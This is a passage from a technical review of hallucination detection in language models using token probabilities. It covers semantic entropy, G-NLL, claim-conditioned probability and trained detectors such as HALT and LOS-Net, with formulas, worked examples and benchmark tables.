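The researchers also used the score to decide which translations to redo. For each of 200 flagged translations, they generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, then kept the best one according to the version of COMET that needs no human translation. Of the flagged translations, 33% had already been correct. After the replacements, 85% were correct, and the share of hallucinations had fallen by about two-thirds.

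These results favour the average because a translation detached from its source is wrong from beginning to end, and an average detects that kind of error best. This reason does not carry over to factual questions. Guerreiro and colleagues did not count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, but such mistakes are a main concern with language models. Because they drew their candidates from the detectors' own lists, the results also don't show how many hallucinations none of the methods detected. They studied only one pair of languages.

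### Token probabilities as a baseline in SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues ran an early test on a general-purpose language model, looking for false statements instead of unfaithful ones. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model when they began, to write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators marked 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as entirely hallucinated, 33.1% as partly inaccurate and 27.0% as accurate. When two annotators checked the same sentence, they agreed moderately well on the three labels and better on whether it was accurate.

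The study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the detector flags. A random score gets an area equal to the target class's share of all sentences, so the baseline for inaccurate sentences is 73.0 out of 100. The table gives the results for GPT-3's own probabilities. The middle column covers entirely hallucinated sentences in passages that are not wholly invented.

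| Score for a sentence | Inaccurate sentences | Entirely hallucinated sentences | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Average negative log-probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Largest negative log-probability | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 |
| Average entropy, top 5 tokens | 80.7 | 37.1 | 52.1 |
| Highest entropy, top 5 tokens | 85.8 | 32.4 | 50.3 |

The least likely token best indicated whether a sentence contained any inaccuracy, while the average across tokens was better at identifying sentences that were hallucinated throughout. This fits the different assumptions behind the two scores, though the differences are only a few points. Both scores did worse than the method Manakul and colleagues proposed, in which a model checks each sentence against twenty further samples. That method scored 93.4 for inaccurate sentences but required much more computation.

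Entropy did worse than the corresponding log-probability score in every column. When the researchers ran the same passages through LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model, entropy did better on inaccurate sentences, scoring about 81 compared with about 75 for log-probability. They had the full distribution for LLaMA but only the top five tokens for GPT-3, and they concluded that five tokens were probably too few.

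That is plausible because a short list can omit so much, but LLaMA was also scoring text that GPT-3 had written. As Manakul and colleagues observe, a word could therefore have a low probability just because LLaMA would have phrased the sentence differently. Entropy does not depend on which word GPT-3 chose, so this problem affects it less. A fair test would compare short and full lists from one model on its own text.

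### Checking only the doubtful parts

Both studies scored whole sentences. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed detecting and correcting hallucinations by validating the parts of a text that the model generated with low confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan list this among the methods that use token probabilities. It uses the score to choose which parts to check against evidence, and the validation step to judge whether a statement is wrong. A false alarm from the score therefore leads to an unnecessary check, but does not by itself mark a correct statement as wrong.

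This approach needs a score for each concept, such as a name or a date. The minimum token probability works well because one wrong token can change who or what a phrase refers to. Suppose a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.98. Their geometric mean is 0.69, which looks fairly safe, but the minimum is 0.35, at the second token, where the model might have continued with a different name. The rest of the name may then follow almost automatically, so its high probability is no evidence that the name is right.

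### The case for scoring only the likeliest answer

Much of the later research moved to sampling several answers and measuring how much they differ. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the model's most likely answer can be enough on its own.

A scoring rule penalizes a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the forecast's most likely answer was the actual outcome and 1 otherwise.

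A model's uncertainty can be measured as the expected penalty under a scoring rule when the outcome is drawn from the model's own answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The logarithmic rule gives the entropy of the answers, 0.90, which depends on all three probabilities. The zero-one rule gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which depends only on the largest. A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so estimating the entropy requires sampling, while the zero-one rule requires only finding the most likely answer and its probability.

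Finding that answer exactly is also impractical. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at every step, and call the resulting score G-NLL:

G-NLL = −Σₜ ln maxᵥ pₜ(v)

This score is the negative total log-probability of the greedy answer. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding picks X and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the best answer starting with Y has probability 0.36. To test how much this matters, the researchers simulated distributions over four-token answers from a vocabulary of 20 tokens, which allows only 160,000 possible answers. The greedy answer's probability was usually close to the true maximum, while estimates of the entropy varied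 widely even with several samples.

The derivation justifies G-NLL as a measure of a model's uncertainty about its own output. The full formula has a second term for the possibility that the model is wrong, which would require averaging over all plausible models. Like most earlier work, the paper leaves this term out because it is too hard to estimate.

### How well G-NLL works

Aichberger and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. The questions came from three datasets, which covered trivia, search queries and elementary mathematics problems. Each model answered in two formats, a short phrase and a full sentence. G-NLL used one greedy answer per question, while the competing methods used ten samples.

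G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best sampling method, a version of semantic entropy that only counts how many samples fall into each group. G-NLL came first in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and labelling method, and its lead was statistically significant in five of them. Even without a clear win, G-NLL is useful because it matches the sampling methods with roughly a tenth of the compute needed for generation.

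The detailed results are less favourable for using G-NLL on a commercial assistant. The closest model in the study to a commercial assistant is the largest instruction-tuned one, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and G-NLL did not come first in any of its three combinations. Every method had difficulty with full sentences. Averaged over the six models, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.72 on short phrases and 0.62 on full sentences when a judge model labelled both. Much of a sentence's total log-probability comes from word choice, so it may help to ask for a bare answer first and score that.

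The labelling method had a larger effect than the choice of score. G-NLL's average AUROC was 0.83 when the researchers labelled the short phrases by word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.72 when they used the judge model. This difference of 0.11 is about eight times G-NLL's overall lead over the best sampling method.

On trivia questions, the researchers also compared ways of generating the single answer to score. Randomly sampled answers gave clearly worse results than greedy ones. Beam search, which often finds a more likely answer by keeping several partial answers at each step, was only slightly better than greedy decoding and took more computation. The score therefore works better if the user sets the temperature to zero or requests a separate greedy answer. The score of a separate greedy answer may not apply to the sampled answer the user sees.

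Aichberger and colleagues oppose length normalisation because the normalised score no longer approximates the probability of the most likely answer. Their objection follows from their theory, and the example of the year in a long sentence shows the practical drawback of normalising. Whether to normalise scores for long answers remains open, because the unnormalised total mostly reflects the number of tokens.

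*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) later compared fourteen scores on question-answering datasets. It averaged the results over several judge models and counted how often each score ranked in the top three. If all fourteen were equally good, each would rank there about 21% of the time. G-NLL did so 38% of the time, while perplexity and the minimum token probability did so 13% of the time each. A length-normalised version of semantic entropy did best, at 56%. The number of tokens in the answer, used alone as a score, reached 31%, so length may explain part of G-NLL's success.

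This supports preferring the total to the average on short answers, but not the stronger claim that G-NLL beats sampling. The original study's three authors all took part, so this is not an independent replication.

G-NLL also scores a single wording, so it overstates the uncertainty when a model divides its probability between equivalent phrasings. A version of the score based on the same theory applies to meanings instead, using the probability of the most likely group of equivalent answers. Estimating that probability requires several samples, which takes more compute than generating a single answer.

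## Scores that compare meanings instead of words

A model assigns probability to strings of tokens, but truth belongs to the claim that a string expresses, and several wordings often share the probability of one claim. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.3) or "Lyon" (0.2). The entropy over strings, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is:

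−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

The first two strings mean the same thing, so their probabilities can be added. This gives 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon, and the entropy falls to 0.50. About half of the original entropy therefore came from the choice of words, which doesn't affect whether the answer is true. Researchers have tried to remove this kind of entropy either by comparing the meanings of several sampled answers or by examining the alternatives to each word within a single answer.

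### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings, 0.50 in the example. The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature. Nobody can list all of a model's possible answers, so they estimate it in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1, and record their token probabilities.
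2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. A second language model judges this with the question in view, because "Paris" states nothing on its own but is a full claim as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute −Σ P(C) ln P(C) over the clusters C.

In step 3 they use length-normalised log-probabilities, though they admit that this has little theoretical justification.

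A text-only version, discrete semantic entropy, replaces step 3 with a count. If eight of ten answers say Paris and two say Lyon, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is again 0.50. It did about as well in their tests. The scores are coarse, because with ten samples the lowest value above zero is 0.33, when a single answer differs from the rest, and the highest is 2.30. Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy to a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of answers and subtracting the result from 1.

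Clustering is the most fragile step. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into two clusters and flagged a correct answer. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, checked entailment judgements by hand on 120 questions whose answers averaged more than 20 tokens, and found about 37% unsatisfactory.

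### What semantic entropy detects

Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random seed. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text.

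Their main test nevertheless counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. It covered six open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic). The models saw no source passages, so a hallucination here is a false answer. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states.

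That lead of 0.10 over string entropy is good evidence that wording was adding noise. But semantic entropy is not the best score everywhere. It did slightly worse than the probability of a single greedy answer in the G-NLL experiments, and Li and colleagues found in 2026 that how well a detector works depends on the task and the model.

Scoring a paragraph takes extra steps, because two samples of a biography may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. The method beat asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required several extra model calls per claim.

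### Weighting tokens by relevance

Duan and colleagues base their method, SAR (shifting attention to relevance), on the observation that a few words carry most of an answer's meaning. SAR has one part for tokens and one for whole answers.

The token part, TokenSAR, measures how much the answer's meaning changes when a token is removed. With g for a similarity between 0 and 1, computed by a small language model:

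relevance Rᵢ = 1 − g(answer, answer without token i)

TokenSAR = −Σᵢ (Rᵢ / Σⱼ Rⱼ) ln pᵢ

For example, the answer "density of an object" might have token probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The average negative log-probability is 0.51, mostly because of "of". If "density" has 85% of the relevance and the other words have 5% each, TokenSAR is 0.28. If the first two probabilities are swapped, so that "density" has the low probability, the average stays at 0.51 but TokenSAR rises to 1.39.

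The sentence part, SentSAR, needs several samples. It raises the probability of each answer sⱼ according to the similar answers sₖ around it, then averages over the samples:

E(sⱼ) = −ln [p(sⱼ) + (1/t) Σₖ g(sⱼ, sₖ) p(sₖ)], with k ≠ j

SentSAR avoids the all-or-nothing decision of clustering. The constant t was 0.001 in the experiments, so an identical second sample counted a thousand times as much as the answer's own probability, which in practice makes SentSAR mostly a measure of agreement between samples.

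The table shows average AUROCs for four instruction-tuned models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions with five samples each.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |
| Total log-probability | 0.675 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 |
| Both parts combined | 0.724 |

Relevance weighting improved on the plain average but hardly at all on the total. Nearly all of the gain came from comparing samples. SentSAR's practical advantage is that it needs few samples. With two, it took 2.6 seconds per question and had AUROCs of 0.708 on science and 0.685 on trivia, while semantic entropy with five took 6.8 seconds and had AUROCs of 0.673 and 0.634.

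TokenSAR fails when an important word has synonyms. If a model writes "huge" with a probability of 0.4 and "big" had most of the remaining probability, the score rises because "huge" is highly relevant and fairly improbable, even though either word would state the same fact.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) avoids sampling by scoring only the first content-bearing token of a greedy answer. It computes the entropy of the top 100 candidates at that position, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Interfaces that return at most 20 candidates cannot supply that list, and if an answer begins with "It's", the informative token may come later.

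### Claim-conditioned probability

Goldshtein and colleagues point out that a model may split its probability between "big" and "huge" or between "big" and "small", and a score based only on the probabilities treats the two cases alike. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) also uses the words themselves. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CCP, separates uncertainty at each word about what the fact is, the only kind that matters for truth, from uncertainty about what to talk about next and how to phrase it.

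To isolate it, they substitute each of the ten likeliest alternatives for the chosen word. A small inference model then decides whether the new text entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. Alternatives that do neither belong to some other claim, so they drop out:

CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

Suppose a model has written "The museum opened in" and the next word is "autumn", which had a probability of 0.3. The alternatives were "fall" (0.3), "spring" (0.1) and "London" (0.3). "Fall" means the same as "autumn", "spring" contradicts it, and "London" begins a different claim, so the calculation leaves "London" out. The claim-conditioned probability (CCP) of "autumn" is the combined probability of "autumn" and "fall" (0.6) divided by the combined probability of "autumn", "fall" and "spring" (0.7). This gives 0.86, even though "autumn" alone had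 a probability of only 0.3. The uncertainty score for a whole claim is 1 minus the product of its words' CCPs, where words such as "the" and "of" always have a CCP of 1.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people, using an automatic checker to label each claim as supported by Wikipedia or not. For three open models writing in English, CCP had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71, about 0.07 above the plain probability of the claim. On 100 claims that people had labelled by hand, CCP reached 0.78, while the automatic checker reached 0.72 even though it could consult Wikipedia. A hundred claims are too few to show that CCP can replace a reference source.

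CCP needs a long enough list of alternatives. Reducing the list from ten to five lowered the AUROC by 0.02, and on GPT-3.5, whose interface returned only five, CCP scored 0.58. If an interface returns only the chosen token, CCP equals 1 for every word and can't help detect hallucinations.

CCP may also add more running time than first measured. Fadeeva and colleagues reported an 8% increase, but left out the time needed to split the text into claims. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) retested CCP on 16 models and four European languages. Its more accurate settings increased running time by 46% on a graphics processor and by up to 369% without one. CCP still had the highest AUROC of the methods they compared, ahead of SAR and the simple probability scores.

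Their own method, KTC, replaces the inference model with word statistics. Two tokens count as contradictory if they appear beside many of the same words on Wikipedia, as "499" and "699" do in prices. The score is high only if several candidates are likely and contradict one another. KTC added under 6% to the running time. Over the claims flagged first, up to the point where each method had caught a fifth of the false claims, its average precision was 78%, compared with 69% for CCP. This matters to anyone who can check only a few claims, though the main comparison used only 698 annotated texts.

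### Asking the model whether its answer is true

A different way to get from wording to truth is to make truth the thing the model predicts. Kadavath and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name P(True). The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the reply:

uncertainty = 1 − P("True" | question, answer, request to judge)

Because the reply is a single token, probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. This requires a second call to the model, which must reread the whole answer but write only one token. A grey-box user can see the exact probability of "True" only if it appears in the top-K list. Otherwise, the user has only an upper limit on that probability.

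In tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, this simple form was close to guessing for three of the four models that wrote in English, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.55, and it reached 0.61 for the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues also showed the model its ten sampled answers and up to 20 labelled examples, and the average AUROC was 0.698. That is well below semantic entropy's 0.790, even though P(True) had labelled examples. P(True) improved with model size, so these figures may understate how well it works on current models, which are much larger than most of those tested.

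P(True) fails when the model repeats an answer's error when judging that answer. A model that learned a misconception from its training text will probably also assign a high probability to the misconception being true.

### Multiplying token confidence by disagreement

Semantic entropy describes the uncertainty of a question, and every answer to that question gets the same score. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that users need a score for the particular answer they receive. They multiply that answer's token uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to M other samples:

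CoCoA = u(answer) × (1/M) Σᵢ [1 − g(answer, sampleᵢ)]

Here u can be the negative log-probability, the perplexity or the average entropy. For an answer with u = 2 and an average similarity of 0.9 to the samples, the score is 0.2. If the similarity drops to 0.4, the score rises to 1.2.

The study measured performance by the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares the improvement from discarding the answers ranked most uncertain with the improvement a perfect ranking would give. The ratio is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives the results for question answering with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

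| Score | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Falcon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| SAR | 0.479 | 0.542 | 0.590 |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.647 |

The combination improved on perplexity by 0.02 to 0.04 here and by about 0.06 in translation, but did slightly worse on summaries with Llama. Perplexity alone beat semantic entropy for every model and task, which conflicts with the earlier finding that semantic entropy often ranks near the top and perplexity seldom does. One likely reason is that Vashurin and colleagues tested only base models, whose token probabilities have not been distorted by post-training. Their results are therefore weak evidence about commercial assistants.

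CoCoA needs the probabilities, the extra samples and a similarity model. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may require too much computation where users need fast replies. Bouchard and Chauhan instead take a weighted average of scores, with weights tuned on graded answers. The average usually beat the individual scores, but each use requires its own set of graded answers.

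### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia. All the answers fall into one cluster, so semantic entropy is zero. CoCoA is also zero, because it multiplies token uncertainty by disagreement, which is zero here. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token log-probability could, in principle, still catch such errors.

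If a model gave the answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, ten independent samples at a temperature of 1 would all be "Sydney" only 0.6% of the time. At a probability of 0.9 this would happen 35% of the time, and at 0.999 it would happen 99% of the time. Full agreement therefore usually means that the model gives the answer a high probability. Token probabilities can also distinguish 0.9 from 0.999, which ten samples cannot do reliably.

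The table compares three one-token answers, each repeated in all ten samples. In each case, a single contradictory alternative has the remaining probability.

| Score | Correct answer, probability 0.95 | Wrong answer, probability 0.90 | Wrong answer, probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoCoA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| CCP uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

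Log-probability and CCP rank the first wrong answer as riskier than the correct one, but they rank the second wrong answer as the least risky of all. It is a high-certainty hallucination, which no formula based on these probabilities can detect. P(True) could flag it only if the model, on rereading the answer, assigned a low probability to its being true.

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how common such cases are. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 on most of their seven datasets. Among questions where a model hallucinated, the share whose answers all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

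Part of that 99% probably comes from the clustering. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, instead of by entailment. Two summaries that differ in one company name or figure can have very similar embeddings and end up in the same cluster. On the financial summaries by GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a version that uses the degree of similarity without clustering reached 0.75. The samples therefore did differ in informative ways that were lost in the clustering.

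The paper's own label-free score, TopK, combines the average entropy of the top five tokens with the variation in confidence across the ten samples. Among questions with a single cluster, its median was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. An uninformative score would put 50% there, so TopK ranged from clearly useful to no help.

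They also used labelled answers to train two methods that combine semantic entropy with token probabilities. Gated uses semantic entropy when there are several clusters and a classifier on token probabilities when there is only one. Stacked gives both to a single classifier for every question. Stacked methods came first in nearly half of the comparisons across models and datasets.

The results for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, favour simpler methods. Averaged over the seven datasets, the AUROC was 0.55 for standard semantic entropy, 0.61 for the better version of Gated, 0.68 for the best versions of CoCoA and Stacked, and 0.69 for TopK. TopK had the highest average even though the interface returned only one candidate per token instead of the five requested, which left it no alternatives to use. Most of the datasets have 200 questions or fewer, one has 30, and on every dataset the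 best method's confidence interval overlaps with that of at least one other method. The gap between semantic entropy and the methods that also use token probabilities is large enough to take seriously, but the order among those methods is not settled.

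## Detectors trained on the whole sequence of probabilities

The total, average and minimum log-probability of an answer do not depend on the order of its tokens. Suppose a ten-token answer has eight tokens with a log-probability of −0.05 and two with −1.5. If the two low-probability tokens begin separate sentences, their low values probably arise because the sentences could have started in several ways. If they are next to each other in a name, the model may have guessed the name. In both cases the total is −3.4, the average −0.34 and the minimum −1.5.

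Order matters partly because hallucinated tokens come in runs. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, measured this on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked every passage that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The median marked passage is five tokens long. After a hallucinated token, the next one is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported token. Itkin also cites Snel and Oh, who found on the same data that entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC near 0.8 but was close to chance on the rest. Averaging entropy over the passage therefore mixes one informative token with several uninformative ones.

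A detector can learn such patterns from labelled answers. Researchers have built a series of these detectors, each using more of the output from a grey-box interface than the one before.

### Summary statistics and weighted entropies

In 2024, Quevedo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on four numerical features of an answer's token probabilities. The probabilities came from an evaluator model, which need not be the model that wrote the answer. A classifier with so few features can learn from a small labelled set, but it discards nearly all information about the order of the tokens.

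Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, start from the entropy of the top-K list. With pₖⱼ for the probability of the k-th likeliest token at position j, they define each rank's contribution and the entropy production rate (EPR) as:

sₖⱼ = −pₖⱼ log₂ pₖⱼ

EPR = (1/n) Σⱼ Σₖ sₖⱼ

EPR is the average token entropy, in bits, with the tail ignored. It gives every rank the same weight and needs no labels. The trained version, WEPR, learns a weight βₖ for each rank's average contribution and a weight γₖ for its largest contribution anywhere in the answer:

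WEPR = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ × meanⱼ(sₖⱼ) + Σₖ γₖ × maxⱼ(sₖⱼ)

With fifteen candidates per token, this is a logistic regression with 31 parameters. The maxima reflect a single uncertain token even in a long answer. Suppose a model is certain of every token except one, where it is evenly split between two candidates. The EPR is 0.05 bits if the answer has 20 tokens and 0.01 bits if it has 100, but the largest contributions of the first two ranks are 0.5 bits each in both cases.

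Moslonka and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained the supervised detectors on answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, using labels from a judge model. People checked 1,333 of these labels and agreed with 95.7% of them. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Test | SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | EPR | Quevedo and colleagues' method | WEPR |
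|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| WebQuestions | 0.641 | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| Annual report | 0.694 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.869 |

Training added 0.07 to EPR's score on TriviaQA but only 0.04 on WebQuestions, which the detectors were not trained on. The last row covers 50 questions about one 81-page company report. The models answered these questions with and without the relevant pages, and the detectors had to identify the answers written without them. Identifying these answers is useful for finding failed document searches, but it doesn't directly measure whether an answer is false.

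The method is also robust to changes in sampling temperature, because the interfaces that Moslonka and colleagues discuss compute log-probabilities before applying the temperature. On the model they checked, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. They warn that WEPR sometimes flags uncertainty about wording, especially at the start of an answer.

*Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals* (Eliseev and Maksimova, 2026) reports a higher AUROC, 0.88, for a classifier that combines summary statistics with the words of the prompt and answer. This is weak evidence because Eliseev and Maksimova deliberately kept the answers to each prompt with the highest and lowest values of a risk score based on log-probabilities, which makes the classes easier to separate with log-probability features.

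### LOS-Net: a transformer over ranked probabilities

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) introduced LOS-Net, which uses the order of the tokens in an answer, unlike WEPR. For every position, it takes the K highest probabilities in descending order, the probability of the chosen token, and that token's rank. The rank helps distinguish cases where the chosen token has the same probability. For example, it shows whether a token with a probability of 0.1 was the most likely of many weak candidates or an unlikely token sampled instead of one with a probability of 0.9.

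A small transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, processes the whole sequence of probabilities and returns one score for the answer. It has about a million parameters and takes about 10 microseconds per answer.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that the network can approximate a broad family of scores of the form:

R = Σᵢ gᵢ × 1[κᵢ ≥ T]

Here gᵢ is a value for token i, κᵢ is a measure of confidence, and the bracket equals 1 if the token passes the threshold T and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the average log-probability when every token passes and gᵢ is the token's log-probability divided by n. It gives the minimum when only the least likely token passes. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on a few thousand answers will find them.

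K was 1,000 in the experiments, far more than a commercial interface returns. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, IMDB questions are about whether a film review is positive, and Movies questions are about film roles. The third column gives results for a transformer that receives only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks.

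| Dataset | Best simple probability score | Semantic entropy | Chosen tokens only, trained | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.650 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Movies | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.748 |
| IMDB | 0.650 | 0.687 | 0.876 | 0.927 |

Including the alternatives to the chosen tokens added 0.03 to 0.05 on every dataset. Training on labels added 0.23 on IMDB, even without the alternatives, but 0.03 or less on the two sets of factual questions. IMDB answers classify sentiment as one of two values, so a detector can learn regularities specific to that task. The results on factual questions better indicate how much a user looking for false claims would gain.

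### HALT: a recurrent network over twenty candidates

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat the log-probabilities as a time series. At each position, the input consists of the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, plus five numbers computed from them:

- the average of the twenty log-probabilities
- the chosen token's rank
- the entropy of the list
- the entropy of the alternatives without the chosen token
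- the change since the previous token in the uncertainty between the chosen token and its strongest rival

HALT uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a sequence one position at a time and carry a summary forward. One GRU runs from the start of the answer and another from the end, so the score at each position can depend on what comes later. HALT then averages the internal responses at the 15% of positions where they are strongest, which keeps a short burst of uncertainty from being lost among confident tokens. The network has about five million parameters.

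Shapiro and colleagues assembled HUB, a benchmark of existing labelled datasets divided by task into ten groups. They trained on 60,008 responses from four groups: chat, question answering, summaries, and text written from structured data. They used the other six groups, which cover reasoning, code and world knowledge, only for validation and testing. A hallucination in HUB can be a false statement, an unsupported one or a faulty step of reasoning, so the overall score combines all three.

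The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinations and for correct responses. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. On HUB's test set, giving every response the same label scores 0.327, and assigning labels at random in the right proportions scores 0.507.

HALT scored 0.670 with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B. A text classifier thirty times the size of HALT, trained on the same responses, scored 0.619, so the log-probabilities contained information that the classifier did not extract from the words. Simple scores sometimes beat HALT on individual tasks. On computer code, for example, the average entropy of the alternatives scored 0.667 and HALT scored 0.477. Results for the smaller groups are uncertain by up to ±0.12.

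#### Does the order of the tokens matter?

Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT with classifiers that receive only summary statistics of the sequence. The better of these scored 0.430, while the sequence models scored 0.551 to 0.670. They conclude that temporal structure adds 12 to 24 points.

That estimate is probably too high. A score of 0.430 is lower than random labelling would get, which suggests that the classifier's threshold did not transfer between tasks, a failure that greatly lowers macro-F1. The sequence models also received information beyond token order that the summary classifiers lacked. A cleaner test would retrain HALT on the same numbers in shuffled order.

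Itkin estimated the effect of token order more carefully, using a related detector that scores individual tokens. This detector also uses a bidirectional GRU, but its inputs include features of the text and a comparison with the source. Its AUROC was 0.840, against 0.730 for a logistic regression that scores each token separately. Itkin attributes 44% of this gain, or about 0.05, to token order, and the rest to the network's greater flexibility and to combining evidence across the sequence. Token order therefore helps, but by much less than the comparison on HUB implies.

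#### How many candidates does a detector need?

HALT's macro-F1 rises with K, but most of the improvement comes early:

| K | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 |
| 5 | 0.635 |
| 10 | 0.658 |
| 15 | 0.661 |
| 20 | 0.670 |

The other detectors also gain little from candidates beyond about the first ten. WEPR's performance levelled off at 8 to 10. LOS-Net's AUROC on HotpotQA with Mistral rose only from 0.718 with ten candidates to 0.729 with a thousand, because the first ten already held 99.5% of the probability on average. OpenAI's limit of 20 candidates therefore matters little for trained detectors. HALT kept most of its performance even when it used only the sequence of the chosen tokens' log-probabilities.

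#### Is the detector only measuring length?

Answer length alone did surprisingly well in one comparison of single-answer scores, so Shapiro and colleagues checked whether it explained HALT's results on the HUB test set. Length had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. HALT's scores also separated hallucinations from correct responses among answers of similar length, so length is not the main explanation for its performance.

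### GURI: which tokens were the alternatives?

None of these detectors uses the candidate tokens themselves, so unlike claim-conditioned probability, they cannot separate doubt about a fact from doubt about wording. Suppose a model has written "The mouse was" and continues with "big", which had a probability of 0.5. The main alternative, with a probability of 0.4, was "small" in one case and "huge" in another. The remaining 0.1 is spread the same way in both cases. The log-probability of "big" (−0.69), the margin (0.1) and the entropy are then the same in both. LOS-Net's full input is also identical, so it gives both cases the same score however it is trained.

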